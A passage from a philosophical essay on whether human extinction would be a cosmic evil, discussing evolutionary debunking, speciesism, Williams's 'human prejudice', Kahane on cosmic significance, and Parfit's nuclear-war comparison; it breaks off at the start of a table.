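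de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, tried to use the argument selectively. Selection gave us a bias towards ourselves and our families, but would hardly have favoured a creature that cared equally about everyone. They conclude that evolution discredits the bias and leaves the principle of impartial concern standing. Kahane replied in *Evolution and impartiality* that the principle is no use unless something is good or bad for the people it covers. Either the evolutionary argument succeeds, and the belief that suffering is bad goes as well, or there is some way to defend that belief, and the argument against partiality fails. Returning to the dispute under the same title, Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, still finds impartial reasons more stable than selfish ones, but argues for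 more scepticism overall.

Street accepts that pain is the hardest case for her view. Patients who take certain drugs or have certain operations sometimes report that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. She argues that if we define pain as the bare sensation, a patient who had come to enjoy it would have no reason to stop it, so the sensation isn't bad in itself. But if a sensation only counts as pain when the creature minds it, then its badness depends partly on the creature's attitude, which realists are supposed to deny.

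A realist can answer that this sort of independence never mattered. Realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit claim that pain is bad whatever anyone believes about its badness, not that it would be bad for a creature that didn't mind it. A burned dog minds being burned, whatever theory of value people adopt. This reply seems strong, and it is consistent with the belief that many of the dinosaurs' deaths were bad for the dinosaurs.

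Other replies defend realism more broadly. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers what follows if the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad is true, and what follows if it is false. If it is true, selection gave us roughly correct beliefs by making us dislike what is bad for us, and no ancestor had to perceive a moral truth. If it is false, we are badly wrong about value, and a realist can accept that. We may not know whether the claim is true, but we were in that position before anyone thought of evolution. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account itself and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

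A Harvard seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes another common realist response, that Street's argument would apply equally to reasons for belief, because evolution also shaped how we weigh evidence. If our reasons for belief depended on our attitudes, so would our reasons for believing in natural selection, and many philosophers find that absurd. Street mentions in a note that she thinks her dilemma does extend to reasons for belief.

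Her own conclusion, in any case, is that realism is false. On her anti-realist view, what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things, and in particular on which of our judgements survive when we test them against the rest. It no longer matters that selection gave us many of our starting points. Broken bones are bad because we take them to be bad and the judgement holds up. The judgement that humans matter more than other animals might also hold up, or we might abandon it as many people have abandoned contempt for outsiders. Street's theory doesn't discredit it in advance, so she turns out to be little help to Premise 3. (Whether a value that depends on our attitudes could count from the cosmic standpoint is a different problem.)

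François Jaquet makes a narrower and more damaging argument in *Speciesism and tribalism*. He argues that our intuition about human importance comes from our tendency to favour our own group, which we already have good reason to distrust when the group is a race or a nation. We can therefore distrust the feeling that humans matter because they are *ours* without also doubting that pain is bad.

But tribal feeling can't explain every judgement that one species is worth more than another. An octopus and a clam are both molluscs, neither belongs to our tribe, and neither ranks above the other in evolution. Yet an octopus explores, solves puzzles and very probably suffers, while a clam has hardly any nervous system, so it seems reasonable to think that an octopus's life is worth more. If it is, Premise 3 is false, and that conclusion doesn't depend on any fondness for humans. A defender of the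 premise could still make the narrower claim that *humans* are worth no more than the species that died in the Cretaceous, but would have to argue for it directly.

### Capacities

The octopus seems worth more than the clam because of what it can do and feel. Peter Singer bases his view of animals and humans on such capacities. He is the best-known critic of speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. Singer holds that similar interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them, so a pig's pain counts as much as an equally bad human pain.

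Singer treats killing differently. In a passage that Bernard Williams quotes in *The Human Prejudice*, Singer and Helga Kuhse say that killing humans is more serious because of our self-awareness, rationality, moral sense and autonomy, or some combination of these. Such capacities make a being a person. Singer also approves of Michael Tooley's definition of persons as beings that can see themselves as continuing over time. If a woman who is saving up to open a bakery dies, she loses the chance to do so as well as her future pleasures, while a clam has no plans to lose.

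If this is right, worth belongs to individuals, and *w*, the worth of what dies in an extinction, is roughly the combined worth of the individuals who die. Nearly all of the eight billion humans alive today are persons or soon will be. *T. rex* may have had a large brain for a dinosaur, but there is no evidence that any dinosaur thought about its life as a whole. Humans would then be worth far more than an equal number of dinosaurs, for a reason unrelated to evolutionary rank.

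Critics usually object that some humans lack these capacities. A newborn baby doesn't see herself as continuing over time, nor does a man in the last stages of dementia, and a chimpanzee may be more self-aware than either. Singer accepts the consequence, because he thinks we should look at a being's "actual characteristics", not what it might become. Williams observes that Singer agrees with opponents of abortion that if abortion is acceptable then so is infanticide, except that they consider this an objection to abortion and Singer considers it an encouragement.

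The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested, without fully committing himself, that it also matters whether a being *could have been* a person. A woman who suffered severe brain damage at birth would have been a person if the delivery had gone well, while a trout could never have been one. This covers the humans whom Singer leaves out. It is less clear why the life someone might have had should make her actual life worth more.

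Kagan also questions Singer's case for equal consideration. GREEA's *New paper of F. Jaquet, « WHAT'S WRONG WITH SPECIESISM »* summarises the challenge as a dilemma. Depending on how the principle is read, it either has counterexamples (someone might think, for instance, that a torturer's pain counts for less than his victim's) or assumes that species is irrelevant, which Singer was supposed to prove.

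People who want to favour all humans often appeal to capacities that most humans have, such as rationality. Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, thinks this would be a mistake even if no human lacked them, because a feature can only justify treating beings differently on the basis of that feature. Suppose a removal firm hires only men because men are on average stronger. If strength matters for the job, the firm can justify choosing people for their strength but not for being men, even if every man in town is stronger than every woman. Likewise, rationality could only justify favouring rational beings.

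This is a good reason not to defend human superiority as such, but it does little to protect the four-premise argument. The hard cases make it difficult to say how we should treat a particular baby or chimpanzee. But they hardly affect how much worth human extinction would destroy, because a great many humans are persons even if some are not.

### A being's own good

In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the American philosopher Paul Taylor argued that every living thing has equal inherent worth, whether or not it has a mind. He also held that every living thing has a good of its own, meaning that things can be good or bad for it. A tree grows towards the light, seals its wounds and sets seed, and drought is bad for it even though it feels nothing. A heap of sand has no good of its own, because nothing can benefit or harm it.

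He thought our belief in human superiority depends on choosing a convenient standard. We point out that humans reason, paint and do mathematics, but cheetahs run faster than we do, eagles see farther, and monkeys climb trees better. Reasoning helps humans live well, as climbing helps monkeys, so if we rank monkeys lower for their mathematics, we are judging them by what is good for humans. He also thought we can't rank ourselves higher for being moral, because a wolf isn't a moral agent and so doesn't fail morally when it eats a lamb.

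Taylor's argument works against people who assume that a human excellence must be an excellence for everything. But every standard anyone has proposed is human, including Taylor's own view that living things have equal worth. If a standard were worthless because humans thought of it, his would be worthless too. We should ask whether a standard favours us without good reason. A standard based on mental capacities ranks an octopus above a clam, and would rank some imaginable aliens above us, so it doesn't seem biased towards humans.

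Taylor also has to show why, if water is good for a tree, it is good that the tree has water. This is Hume's question again, and Taylor granted that having a good of its own doesn't logically give a being inherent worth. But he thought anyone who really understood living things as fellow members of one community, each pursuing its own good, would find it reasonable to respect them all. Many people who understand ecology well, however, don't find it reasonable to respect a patch of mould.

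Equal worth also has consequences that are hard to accept. Taylor allowed people to kill disease-causing organisms in self-defence, and his principles for other conflicts let them eat plants rather than starve. But if a carrot has as much inherent worth as a child, it is puzzling why our need for food should so easily justify killing the carrot.

Of the three grounds, this one comes closest to supporting Premise 3. Taylor wrote that if the rest of the community of life could speak, it would probably greet the end of humanity with a hearty "Good riddance!", though he didn't recommend that end, since humans have inherent worth too. But species can be equal either because humans are worth very little or because everything else is worth a great deal, and Taylor believed the second. There are about three trillion trees alive today, several hundred for each person. Even if the end-Cretaceous forests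 held far fewer, the impact must have killed vastly more organisms than there are humans. If each was worth as much as a human being, *w* for that extinction was enormous, so anyone who uses Taylor's equality to support Premise 3 will find it very hard to maintain Premise 2, that the event was not a cosmic evil.

### Loyalty to our own species

Williams agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe. He rejected the idea of a cosmic standpoint, and thought that humans may favour humans anyway. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational they are. For Williams, this reflects only the fact that human beings matter more *to us*. Similarly, a mother who pulls her own son from a river before another boy needn't think that her son is worth more.

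Williams thinks favoring humans works differently from racism, though Singer would call it a similar prejudice. When racists had to justify themselves, they usually claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false but at least looked like a reason. People who help someone because "it's a human being" don't feel the need to give a further reason. Another difference is that women and black people could speak up against their oppressors, while other animals can't ask us for a justification, so the only question that arises between us and them is how we should treat them.

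Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who replied that the difference is an accident of history, since racists could also have used "he's white" as a bare reason, without any false science. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked. That may be so, but Savulescu's point still stands, because a racist who offered no further reason would be no more respectable than one who offered bad ones. Williams concedes that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference.

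Savulescu also considers species boundaries arbitrary. He imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably go on treating them as before, so he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau thinks this shows only that *biological* species doesn't matter. On his view, we care about an everyday idea of humanity that is older than biology, and the silicon people would still belong to it. If he is right, what we care about isn't strictly *Homo sapiens*, because on the lineage view of species, the silicon people wouldn't be members if they shared no ancestors with us.

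In his best argument, Williams asks his critics in return why rationality and self-awareness should matter morally if being human does not. If we value these traits because we happen to have them, we value being human for the same reason. If the world is simply better for containing them, Williams suspects that we are imagining our talents "being cheered on by the universe". Teaching notes from the College of Charleston, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, offer a sensible reply. Someone who values complex culture can apply the same standard to other animals and rank those that have culture above those that don't, which gives a reason that "it's a human being" does not. The notes also point out that a person can judge suffering to be bad without claiming to speak for the cosmos.

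Williams also objected to impartial concern for suffering. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much good and harm they produce, sometimes imagine an ideal observer who takes in all the suffering in the world equally. Williams says that if we shared this experience for a few seconds, we would find it so unbearable that we would annihilate the planet if we could. According to Grau, Singer and Savulescu both objected that the observer would take in all the happiness too, and Singer said that only an extreme pessimist would expect the observer to choose destruction. Grau doubts that any amount of happiness would console a sane person who felt every creature's pain. Grau may be right about what a person could bear, but that doesn't show that the creatures would be better off dead. A surgeon who felt all her patients' pain couldn't operate either, and we wouldn't draw that conclusion about her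 patients.

### The benevolent aliens

Williams ends with a test case from science fiction. Intelligent aliens arrive who are kind, reasonable and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much attachment to one's own species causes trouble, so they offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and of as much of our culture as necessary. Some humans, the collaborators, want to accept, while others, the resisters, organise under the slogan "Defend humanity".

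Williams thinks the resisters are appealing to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species. We seldom need to state it, because no other creature on Earth could appeal to a similar loyalty of its own. In a worse version of the aliens' plan, they study our history and conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe won't improve until we are gone. A person who rejects all bias towards humans might have to agree with them. If she hesitated, she couldn't be sure that her reluctance wasn't one more selfish prejudice. Williams says the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

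Many people on the wrong side of a war have had an answer to that question. We still have to work out which loyalties are acceptable, as stated in the Charleston teaching notes. Williams knew that appeals to group identity have often come with lies and violence, but he offers no clear way to tell a decent loyalty from a vicious one.

A critic of speciesism can also oppose the aliens without any loyalty to humans, because the aliens plan to kill billions of persons who want to go on living. Suppose they planned instead to exterminate a civilisation of crab-like persons who lived on a planet we had never visited and behaved no better than we do. We would have no species loyalty to them, but exterminating them would seem just as wrong. So loyalty may explain why we would fight hardest for our own side, but it doesn't seem to explain why extermination is wrong.

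Loyalty therefore gives no reason to reject Premise 3. Williams never claimed that humans are worth more from an impartial standpoint, and a resister could accept all four premises and the conclusion and still fight to the death for humanity.

### The last man

The philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) presented a different thought experiment at a philosophy congress in 1973. The last man on Earth, having survived the collapse of civilisation, sets about destroying every animal and plant he can before he dies, perhaps painlessly. Routley thought that traditional Western ethics allowed this, since the man harms no other person, and that this showed a flaw in traditional Western ethics.

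How we judge him depends on what we think gives a species its worth. The table compares these judgments for different things he might destroy, assuming that he succeeds completely and that nobody suffers.

| What remains when he begins | Capacities | A being's own good | Loyalty to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and plants | Wrong, because the animals lose lives they would have enjoyed | Wrong | No objection |
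| Only plants, with millions of years ahead of them | Wrong only if animals might evolve again | Wrong | No objection |
| Only plants, on the day before a collision destroys the Earth | No objection | Wrong, though each plant loses only a day | No objection |

Loyalty alone gives no reason to condemn the man, because there is no other human left to be loyal to. Williams could still condemn him. He thought that sympathy for other animals was part of human life, as the word "humane" suggests, and someone who kills every deer in the forest for no reason badly lacks that sympathy. But this is a criticism of the man, and it doesn't explain what was good about the deer.

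In the first version, most people think the man does something terrible, and this seems a sound objection to the view that only humans have worth. But it doesn't prove Taylor's view that all living things have equal worth, because a person can think that the deer's lives are worth a great deal and that human lives are worth more.

The last version tests only Taylor's ground, and our reaction is much weaker. We may also be reacting to the man. Suppose instead that no human is left, and lightning burns the last plants on the day before the collision. If this hardly seems to matter, then the man's contempt for living things disturbed us much more than the lost day of growth did.

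The middle version is harder. Someone who minds the loss of the plants there, but not on the eve of the collision, probably cares about what might have evolved from them. Many people have the same concern about an asteroid that leaves the Earth as bare rock. It also matters for human extinction. A virus that killed only humans would leave the animals that the last man destroys and whatever might descend from them, while a catastrophe that killed everything would leave nothing on Earth with worth on any of these three grounds.

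## Whether anything can be good or evil on a cosmic scale

Even if a human being is worth more than a dinosaur or a deer, the loss of every human might still be too small to count as a cosmic evil. Some philosophers go further and argue that nothing is good or bad on a cosmic scale. If they are right, there is little point in asking whether human extinction would be a cosmic evil.

The phrase people usually use, "the point of view of the universe", comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In a sentence quoted in Goodreads' *The Methods of Ethics Quotes*, he says that from this point of view, one individual's good is "of no more importance" than another's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case. If a woman has one dose of medicine, and it would help a neighbour's sick son more than her own, from this point of view it would be better for the neighbour's son to have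 it.

The phrase is a metaphor for impartiality, but Sidgwick also believed that ethical judgements are objective truths that we can know by reason, according to Shortform. Later philosophers have disagreed about whether we can use the metaphor without sharing his belief.

### Seeing ourselves from outside

Most people who imagine the Earth from far away don't think about impartiality. They just feel small. Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, collects some of the figures responsible. Light takes 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, which is one of perhaps two trillion galaxies in the observable universe. If we shrink the universe's 13.8 billion years to one calendar year, our species arrives about eleven minutes before midnight on 31 December. (Hughes makes it 22:24, which fits the first members of the genus *Homo* better than our own species.)

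Nagel (1971), in *The Absurd*, argued that our small size and short lives can't be what makes life absurd. If nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now won't matter then. Living for ever wouldn't help, since a life that is absurd for seventy years would still be absurd if it never ended. Being large enough to fill the universe wouldn't help either.

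Nagel's own explanation starts from ordinary absurdity, which involves a clash between pretension and reality, as when a man's trousers fall down while he is being knighted. He thinks every human life contains such a clash. We take our health, jobs and appearance very seriously, but we can also step back and watch ourselves as we might watch an ant. We then find that we can justify our seriousness only by the standards we were trying to question. A mouse works hard to stay alive too, but its life isn't absurd, because it can't see that it is only a mouse.

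Joining something larger than ourselves doesn't solve the problem, because we can also step back from the progress of science or the glory of the state. Nagel imagines that other creatures bred humans for meat. We would then be part of a larger plan, but our lives would mean no more to us than before. He concludes that talk of distant stars and long ages is a metaphor for stepping back.

Nagel's argument doesn't support the claim that human extinction wouldn't be a cosmic evil. He says that when we step back, we find no standards at all, so we don't discover that we fall short of what is really important. Without a standard, we can't call the end of humanity either trivial or a disaster. Stepping back also doesn't show that our ordinary judgements are mistaken. Nagel says that nobody needs a further reason to take aspirin for a headache. He recommends "irony instead of heroism or despair",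 as quoted in lecture notes for Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy* (2023).

### A test that nobody set

Williams defended loyalty to our own species, but he had much less patience with people who feel that humans are insignificant in the universe. In *The Human Prejudice* he traces this feeling to religion. Nearly all Renaissance thinkers assumed that humans have a definite measure of importance in the scheme of things. Petrarch's followers thought humans were important because they are splendid, while Martin Luther thought they are wretched but that their wretchedness matters enormously to God. Bertrand Russell no longer believed in God, but when he wrote about our tiny planet and the pitiless expanses of space, he seemed to assume that this measure still exists and that humans have almost no importance by it.

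Williams calls this a muddle. If there is no God and no cosmic point of view, there is no test of cosmic importance for us to fail. Regretting that we failed it would be like moving to a country that has no driving test and regretting that you haven't passed it. Williams considers absolute importance a relic of a time when people believed the world was enchanted. He thinks human life can matter or fail to matter only from our own point of view.

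If Williams is right, the conclusion of the four-premise argument is true but useless. Human extinction would not be a cosmic evil, because nothing is, not even a machine that tortured every animal on Earth for a billion years. We could leave the dinosaurs out of the argument. Nobody could take comfort from the conclusion, since extinction wouldn't be *unimportant* on the cosmic scale either.

Kahane replies that Williams confuses the scope of a value judgement with the source of value. A judgement's scope is how much it takes into account, such as a street, a country or a planet, and the cosmic standpoint has the widest scope. It leaves open whether value comes from our attitudes, so even an anti-realist like Street can adopt it, just as an anti-realist about mathematics can calculate the age of the universe. And if natural science has no room for objective value, that would be equally true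 in a universe the size of a matchbox, so the size of the universe is irrelevant to that dispute.

It sounds odd that something could matter on a cosmic scale because of attitudes that evolved on one planet, but some anti-realist views already imply something just as odd about the distant past. On these views, if a prehistoric mammal died in agony, its agony was bad because of attitudes that humans formed millions of years later. Kahane says that if this is a problem, it is a problem for those views and not for the cosmic standpoint. So Street's theory doesn't rule out cosmic evils.

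If value depends on *each* valuer's attitudes, humans and very different aliens might reach opposite verdicts on the same universe without either being mistaken. Kahane deals with this rather quickly, pointing out that anti-realists don't have to be relativists of this kind. That is true, but some of them are. For a relativist, "cosmic evil" can only mean evil by our standards, applied to the whole universe. Even so, Williams gives no good reason why we can't make such a judgement.

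Someone might still ask *to whom* things are supposed to matter. Kahane answers that we only need to be able to compare how much good and harm different things involve, which we do all the time. A relief agency can send more help to the worse of two earthquakes without first finding somebody to whom that earthquake matters more. We can still compare good and harm in this way if things can only be good or bad *for* people and animals.

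A nihilist, who thinks nothing matters, would reject every such comparison. But nihilism doesn't help a defender of the four-premise argument, because it would mean that extinction isn't bad for humans either.

### Small and important

Kahane says that if something is valuable in itself, its surroundings can't make it less valuable. A toothache hurts as much in a large room as in a small one. He quotes Russell's later remark that Isaac Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus, though we don't value him less for it. He also quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who was unimpressed by the size of the stars because they can't think or love. Our eventual extinction can't cancel the value of our lives either, just as a couple's deaths don't change the fact that their marriage was happy.

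How much attention something deserves can change with what it is compared to. After a week with soldiers wounded in the American Civil War, the poet Walt Whitman wrote to his mother that nothing people usually call trouble seemed worth talking about. Those troubles were as bad as they had always been, but he had seen much worse. Similarly, an accident that fills pages of the *Didcot Gazette* might get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in a history of England. Kahane calls this relative quality significance. He thinks we feel insignificant because we imagine our significance shrinking as the scale grows, until none is left on the scale of the universe.

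But significance shrinks only if the wider view brings in other things that matter. England contains many accidents besides the one in Didcot. The space between the galaxies, as far as we know, contains nothing that deserves any attention. Kahane's argument is short:

- We have value.
- If we are alone, nothing else in the universe has value.
- So, if we are alone, we are the only thing of value in the universe, and therefore of immense cosmic significance.

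The conclusion depends on a view of significance that Kahane spells out in a later paper. On this view, something is important in a domain to the extent that it makes a difference to the total value there, compared with other things in the domain. Ben Jonson was an important Elizabethan playwright, but he would have been more important if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson's own plays and influence had been the same. If only one thing in the universe has value, it makes all the difference to the universe's total value.

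The difference could be for the worse. Pessimists who think life contains more suffering than happiness can accept every step of the argument and conclude that we are the most significant thing in the universe, and that the universe is bad because of us. So even if we are alone, we can't infer that our extinction would be a cosmic evil without first showing that our survival would be good.

### Canyons and toads

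The claim that nothing else has value may seem too strong. Some people think natural beauty has value even if nobody ever sees it. If the Grand Canyon has this kind of value, then presumably so does Valles Marineris, a much larger canyon system on Mars, and so do trillions of canyons on other planets. Each might be worth very little, but together they could be worth far more than we are.

Kahane finds it absurd that we could be insignificant because there are so many canyons. Hardly anyone thinks that an asteroid that killed everything on Earth would improve the planet if it left a magnificent row of craters. To avoid the absurdity, he suggests that canyons may be valuable only when someone contemplates them, or that their value may be of a lower kind, so that no number of canyons could be worth as much as one mind. The first suggestion is simpler, and it fits Sidgwick's view in *Methods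 of Ethics* that a mind's relations to the world have no ultimate value apart from the consciousness that goes with them. The second awkwardly implies that all the canyons in the universe together would matter less than one snail's mild discomfort, though this may not be so hard to accept about canyons.

Whether we count as "alone" also depends on what has value. If only beings that can feel have value, we could be alone even if another planet were covered in moss. On Taylor's view, every living thing has inherent worth, so we would be alone only if there were no life anywhere else, not even bacteria.

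A different difficulty is that other animals on Earth can also feel, so humans are not the only sentient beings even if the rest of the universe is dead. The short argument therefore shows only that *life on Earth* might be immensely significant. To show the same of humans in particular, Kahane needs the further claim that human intelligence brings a superior kind of value, which the argument from capacities supports. He adds that we would be important even if we were worth no more than other animals, because our actions affect so many of them.

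A virus that killed only humans wouldn't destroy all the value in the universe, even if nothing of value existed beyond the Earth, because other animals would survive. The proportion it destroyed would depend on how much more a human life is worth than, say, a whale's.

The philosopher David Benatar objects that if this reasoning gives humans immense cosmic significance, it gives toads an impressive amount too. Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, accepts this and asks us to imagine holding a toad and realising that nothing remotely like it exists beyond the Earth. This is a good answer to the charge that the conclusion is absurd. But it also shows how little it can take to be significant, since even one snail would be the most important thing in an otherwise empty universe.

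### One civilisation or a thousand

Nobody knows whether the universe contains other minds. Kahane thinks that if it does, it probably contains a great many, and that our extinction would then matter less. This is only partly right, as a toy case shows. Suppose that each civilisation is worth 1 unit of value and that nothing else has value.

| | One civilisation, alone | One of 1,000 equals |
|---|---|---|
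| Value in the universe | 1 | 1,000 |
| Value lost if one civilisation ends | 1 | 1 |
| Share of all value lost | 100% | 0.1% |
| Value left | 0 | 999 |

If there were 999 other civilisations, our share would fall from 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and we would be less significant. But our extinction would be no less bad, because the same people would die and lose the same years of life whether or not anyone lived elsewhere.

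The same is true of people on Earth. The world had about one billion people in 1800 and has more than eight billion now, so each person's share of the population is less than an eighth of what it was then. If a smaller share made a death less bad, a murder today would be less than an eighth as bad as one in 1800, which nobody believes. Kahane says that if you lie in agony among row after row of other sufferers, your pain disappears into the multitude, but it hurts just as much, even though a nurse may have less time for you.

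If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations, the end of one would not reduce the total, because infinity minus one is still infinity. But the total would also stay the same if a million civilisations ended, or if each of them suffered terribly first. It seems much more likely that totals are a poor guide in an infinite universe than that none of this would be bad. We can avoid the problem by considering what is lost instead of what remains.

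We could also judge a universe by the average value of its civilisations. If there are 1,000 civilisations, each with a value of 1, and one ends, the average is still 1, so by this measure nothing bad has happened. But the average would also still be 1 if 999 of them ended, so it is not much use for deciding how bad the loss of one would be.

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Kahane says that being the only minds in the universe would increase our value, as an antique statue becomes more precious when few others like it survive. If being alone made a civilisation worth 1.2 units instead of 1, its loss would be worse. But a rare statue is precious largely because people want to see, study or own it, and the only civilisation in the universe would have no outsiders to want these things. Rarity doesn't make pain worse either. A disease's only victim suffers no more than she would if it had thousands.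 In his reply to Benatar, Kahane accepts that a thing's value doesn't depend on what else of value exists, and he no longer relies on rarity.

Other civilisations could make our extinction less bad if they replaced some of what was lost. Suppose our extinction lost 1 unit of value, but a neighbouring civilisation later settled the planets our descendants would have settled, producing 0.4 units that wouldn't otherwise have existed. The net loss would be 0.6 units. The neighbours' existence alone wouldn't reduce the loss.

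### Importance and power

Hughes thinks Kahane has misunderstood what makes people feel insignificant. Pascal wrote that the silence of infinite space frightened him, and John Updike and Carl Sagan wrote in similar terms. All three mention how small and short-lived we are, but none says that other civilisations might exist. When Hughes imagines that we are alone in a barren universe, he feels no more important, and if anything he feels worse.

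His explanation is that we lack causal power. A mass of warm, moist air can be significant because it turns a storm into a hurricane, even if the hurricane harms nobody. In this sense we are insignificant, because nearly everything in space is beyond our control. Hughes suspects that we would feel pleased with ourselves if we could steer distant galaxies. This could also explain why people apparently felt less insignificant when they believed the universe was small and the Earth was at its centre.

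Kahane responds by imagining a machine that changes the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies. No life exists on these planets or ever could, so their orbits make no difference to anyone. The machine would give us enormous causal reach, but operating it would be about as meaningful as rolling rocks up a hill. Even people who crave power usually want power over other people.

Hughes could still be right about where the feeling comes from, since people can feel bad without good reason. But he agrees that power is worth having only for what we can do with it, and that most of what matters to us is here on Earth. His theory therefore gives no reason to think that our extinction would matter less because it wouldn't affect the stars.

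Benatar told Ohlin (2017) that people can create some meaning in their lives, but that life has no ultimate purpose. He also argues that because nothing we do has any effect beyond the Earth, our lives have no importance beyond it. Unlike Hughes, he thinks this is regrettable.

Kahane objects that "the broader universe" can mean either everything apart from the Earth or everything including it. We may have no effect on everything else, but we are part of the whole, and a part can change the value of a whole without acting on the other parts. Suppose a man has a pleasant life until its last month, which he spends in terrible pain. The pain can't affect anything that happened earlier, yet it makes his life as a whole much worse. Similarly, the end of humanity could make the history of the universe worse even if it had no effect beyond the Earth.

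This seems to me the right answer to Benatar, and his starting point, that we have no influence beyond the Earth, may itself be unjustified. As Kahane notes, our space probes and radio signals already have slight effects beyond the Earth, and our descendants might travel much farther. If importance did require influence over other worlds, extinction would end our chance of gaining that influence. Trisel (2019), in *How Human Life Matters in the Universe*, goes further, arguing that humans have already overcome their limits in ways that give human life some cosmic meaning.

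A stronger objection from Benatar is that we could have the most value in the universe without having much. The bowhead whale can live for 200 years or more, and may live longer than any other animal in the universe, but 200 years is very short compared with the age of the universe. Kahane replies that importance is comparative, so the most valuable thing in the universe is important however little value it has. He adds that the value of billions of people and trillions of other animals doesn't seem negligible.

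His reply works for importance but not for evil, because how bad a loss is depends on how much value is lost, and the most important thing in the universe may still have little value. If the only mind in the universe belonged to a snail, its painless death would destroy everything of value, but it would be strange to call this worse than a war that kills millions of people in a crowded universe.

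### The only moral agents

Toby Ord, who worked with Sandberg and Drexler on the Fermi paradox calculation, gives a different reason why we might be important. In *The Precipice* (2020) he considers the possibility that humans are the only moral agents who will ever exist, meaning beings who can choose something because it is right. If so, he argues, we alone are responsible for the history of the universe, and if we die out, nobody will ever again try to make it better.

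Ord's argument singles out humans because they are moral agents and whales are not, so it doesn't need to assume that a human life is worth more than a whale's. It also doesn't need to assume that the rest of the universe has no value. Suppose a million other planets are full of animals that suffer as much as wild animals do here, and moral agents will never evolve on any of them. Those animals would greatly reduce our significance by Kahane's measure but increase it by Ord's, since nobody else could ever help them.

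But we would have to be able to reach them and do more good than harm there. Moral agents are also the only beings who can do wrong, and humans have built factory farms as well as hospitals. In the last sentences of *On What Matters*, which Kahane quotes, Derek Parfit says only that it *may* depend on us and our successors whether the existence of the universe turns out to have been worthwhile. Ord's argument gives us a reason to take great care with our choices, but it shows that our extinction would be a great loss only if we would probably use our power well.

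### What "cosmic evil" can mean

The universe doesn't care about anything, so there are no cosmic evils if the term means something the universe cares about. The term could also mean something that disturbs the universe on a large scale, but then a supernova might qualify even if it harmed nobody, so this isn't what people are arguing about.

Two sensible readings remain. A cosmic evil could be a loss that makes up a large *share* of all value, or one that is very large in *amount*, judged impartially. The earlier definition, on which a cosmic evil is large enough to matter even compared with everything else of value, fits either reading.

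On the share reading, we can't tell whether human extinction would be a cosmic evil without knowing who else exists in the universe. The lone snail's death would also be a cosmic evil, while the torture of a billion people might not be one if the universe were crowded enough. The amount reading avoids these results and seems closer to what we mean when we call something terrible. However, no exact amount marks the threshold, *t*, so we have to set it with examples, such as whether a loss would be far greater than the losses in the worst wars and plagues in history. This is vague, but we can recognise some wars as terrible even though our idea of a terrible war is also vague.

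The four-premise argument is valid whether badness is measured as an amount or as a share of a total, as long as its defenders use the same measure throughout. Converting amounts to shares divides the badness of human extinction and that of the end-Cretaceous extinction by the same total, which doesn't change how they rank. But defenders can't say that the dinosaurs' extinction was no cosmic evil because the amount lost was small, and then that human extinction would be no cosmic evil because we are a tiny share of a vast universe.

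Premise 2 can be defended on the share reading even if only the Earth has ever had creatures that can feel. In that case the asteroid killed a large part of everything of value that existed that day, but the cosmic standpoint includes all times, and the animals that died belonged to one generation among many millions. The same reasoning makes human extinction look smaller. By a common estimate, the eight billion people alive today are only about 7 per cent of the 117 billion humans ever born. On either reading, the size of the loss depends heavily on whether it includes the people who would have lived later.

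## What would be lost if humanity ended

When the dinosaurs died out, they lost the years they would otherwise have lived. Humans would lose those years too if they went extinct, but many philosophers think there would also be a loss of another kind, such as the loss of future generations or of science and art. If they are right, human extinction would differ from the end-Cretaceous extinction in a way that matters, which would count against Premise 4.

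The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes *going extinct*, the process by which the last humans die, from *being extinct*, the later state in which no humans exist. The distinction is similar to that between dying and being dead. A person can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or dread both.

Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. People who hold an equivalence view, as Torres does with some qualifications, think nothing else about extinction could be bad. People who hold a further-loss view think being extinct would also be bad. A third group thinks being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of its members condemn killing anyone to bring that about.

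"Humanity" here means *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers writing about extinction use the word in many ways and have never clearly agreed on its meaning.

### The last 80 million deaths

Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone (online encyclopedia entry *Derek Parfit*). Everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

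With today's population of 8 billion, the 99 per cent war would kill 7.92 billion people and leave 80 million alive. Killing the survivors would add 80 million deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. The first 7.92 billion deaths are 99 times as many, so anyone who counts only deaths should disagree with Parfit.

The result changes if we also count the people who would have lived later. Suppose the survivors of the 99 per cent war doubled in number every 50 years, about as fast as the world's population grew in the middle of the twentieth century. They would be back to 8 billion in about 330 years. If the population had instead stayed at 8 billion, with everyone living to 100, about 27 billion people would have been born in that time, which is the most lives the war could have prevented. The table assumes that humans would otherwise have lasted another 10 million years.

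| Step | Deaths added | Future lives prevented |
|---|---|---|
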